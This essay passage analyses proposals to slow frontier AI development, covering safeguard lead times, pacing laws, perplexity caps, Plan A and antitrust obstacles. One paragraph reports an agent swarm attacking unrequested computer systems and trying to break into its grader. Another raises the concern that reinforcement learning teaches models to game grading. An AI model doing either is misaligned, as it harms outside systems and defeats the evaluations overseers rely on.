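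Laws and inspections speed up even less. Suppose a safeguard takes 30 months, of which 12 are research and programming and 18 are legislation, hiring and inspections. A dangerous capability is also 30 months away, so the safeguard will be just in time. Then AI makes the research and programming four times as fast, and doubles the pace at which the capability approaches:

Safeguard: 18 + 12/4 = 21 months  
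Capability: 30/2 = 15 months

The safeguard is now six months late, even though AI helped its builders more than it did the capability's developers. It would still take 18 months if AI did all the research and programming instantly. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, a safeguard that would have been just in time will still be ready in time only if AI can take over at least half of its schedule.

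Companies also decide how much of AI's help goes to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Outsiders could then see whether safety teams were getting a share of the faster tools and the chips to run them.

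### Whether people used the time they had

Slower progress helps society respond only if society uses the extra time, and experts mostly think it hasn't so far. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running project based at Stanford University, published its third report in 2026. A summary of it in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* says that AI "has outrun both expectations and governance". Stanford's *AI Index report* for the same year finds that rules, testing methods and schools are struggling to keep up.

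In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts, summarised in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI by 2035. More than 80% expected the rules to be fragmented, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. The respondents mostly study governments and diplomacy, so their forecasts are better evidence about institutions than about AI. Their pessimism fits the record of the EU, where legislators had a draft law in 2021 and will still be waiting in 2028 for some of its duties to take effect.

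In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks this made little sense at the time, because models couldn't yet act as agents or deceive people in any significant way. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". That is a fair reason for laboratory research to have waited, but a weaker one for institutions, because a government could have hired technical staff and given inspectors legal powers in 2023 without better models.

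A small accident has since had some of the effect that the foreign policy experts predicted. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems it had not been asked to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that was grading it. The damage was minor, but Amodei cites the incident and AI's growing role in AI research as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. The warning seems to have led the White House, within months, to back embedded evaluators in an accord on superintelligence and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but laws take longer to pass.

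### A speed limit

Amodei wants to pace AI development, which he says is different from halting it. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In November he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and limits on the overall pace.

Anthropic has begun taking small steps to slow its own development. *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay (Parekh, 2026), reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

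To estimate roughly how much such waits could matter, suppose a company finishes a better model every 120 days, each model helps to build the next, and no useful work gets done during the wait.

| Wait | Length of one cycle | Pace compared with no wait | If the pace had already doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days | 0.90 | 1.8 times the old pace |
| 60 days | 180 days | 0.67 | 1.3 times |
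| 90 days | 210 days | 0.57 | 1.1 times |

In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. A company whose pace had doubled would therefore move faster than it used to, even with a 90-day wait. The wait might still be worthwhile, because evaluators would get three months to examine each model before it helped design its successor.

### A limit on capability

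In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to themselves. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

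OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. After reading part of a text, a model gives a probability to each word that might come next. If *p₁*, *p₂*, …, *pₙ* are the probabilities it gave to the words that did come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that companies agreed not to go below. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

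Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a yardstick because it reflects improvements in training methods. These methods have recently become about three times as efficient each year, so under a fixed cap on computing power, a company could train a model with nine times the effective compute two years from now. A cap on perplexity would not allow that increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who makes a similar point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity figures even though competitors can use them to see where it stands.

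Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He publishes Anthropic's figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but gives three objections to basing limits on it. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it covers only the first stage of training, on text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. Companies could easily game it. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, since they could keep improving a model that way after reaching the limit.

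Kaplan's last point is the most serious. Reinforcement learning is the usual explanation for the 2024 speed-up, and Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, fears that it teaches models to game their grading. A limit on loss alone might therefore slow the safer part of training and speed up the riskier part. Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements, so Kaplan's criticism is more a reason to add those measurements than to give up on limits.

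### Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called for companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align an AI that could take over AI research, and they warn that China could probably steal the method for training it.

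AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, lays out a scenario called Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040. AI Futures Project recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal. The two countries regulate frontier AI together, so neither has to fear that the other will cut corners and race ahead. Companies have to make their research public, other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, and researchers spend the decade working on alignment.

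The economy and the job market would still change quickly under Plan A. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan would give alignment researchers about ten more years, but a government that needs ten years to reform pensions and taxes would still be late. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We’re not exactly de-growthers," and said that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth.

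Other researchers would go further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they give the full text of an example treaty that would forbid superintelligence until people can develop it safely. They concede that this would forgo some benefits, give up the US lead, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors, but they think racing is more dangerous. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

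### Rivals, antitrust law and inspectors

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The harm isn't always obvious. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day it announced its delay, though a single day's trading is weak evidence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and doubts that companies should police themselves. A shared limit can protect whoever is ahead, so rivals and the public have good reason to want someone else to set it.

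Antitrust law makes a joint slowdown harder. US law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, even for a good cause. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would endanger the public. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and want safety talks to be structured differently. Pachocki's version may be easier to defend, because each company would adopt the limits separately, but a court might still ask whether the companies had agreed on them first. A law that bound every company would avoid the problem, but it would take time to pass and come into force.

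Governments and companies would also have to agree on what counts as slowing down. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) considers a limit on the computing power that companies use to improve their models. Companies would have an incentive to relabel such work as safety research or product development. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but it would hold back safety research too. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt narrow kinds of work and count doubtful cases as capability work.

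Inspectors checking an agreement between countries would mostly have to watch chips and data centres. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* notes that Plan A depends on this, because it assumes that the most dangerous progress needs large data centres and scarce chips. That assumption gets weaker as training methods improve. If methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. A treaty that lasted until 2040 would also have to slow the improvement of methods, which inspectors can't see by satellite.

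The experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey thought a deal between the US and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement, though the think tank calls the prospect dim. Rival powers have sometimes moved quickly once their leaders wanted an agreement. In 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the treaty banning most nuclear tests in under two weeks, and it took effect that October. But talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, and other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from far away.

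### The case against slowing

Some critics don't accept that AI development is dangerously fast. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports on sceptics of Anthropic's earlier call, in June 2026, for a way to jointly slow or pause development. One sceptic, Noah Giansiracusa, saw no cause for concern and thought that more AI-written code only showed that the technology was useful. That view was easier to defend before METR's study of Anthropic, although the company may just have been catching up with OpenAI.

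A delay also postpones the benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay costs about 6 million lives. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would then save more lives than it costs if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than

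6 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.075 percentage points

Someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept a year's delay if they think the research done in that time would remove even a hundredth of that risk. Someone who thinks the worst realistic outcome is an expensive cyberattack, or that another year of research would achieve nothing, should reject it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much danger there is and whether the extra time would be used well. The record of the past few years gives some reason to doubt that it would be.

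Amodei himself rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A pause could also end in a sudden jump. Suppose companies stop large training runs for two years, while the supply of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and methods keep becoming three times as efficient. The first company to resume could then train a model with

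2.5² × 3² ≈ 56

times the effective compute of the last one. Without the pause, companies would have reached the same level through a series of models, and people could have learned from the milder failures along the way.

The jump would probably be smaller than that, because researchers need large experiments to improve their methods and companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training. Its size also depends on the kind of slowdown. A ban on large training runs alone would let everything else, including chips and training methods, keep advancing during the ban. Under a limit that rises in steps, as Altman and Brockman propose, companies would still produce the intermediate models, and safety researchers would have longer to study each one.
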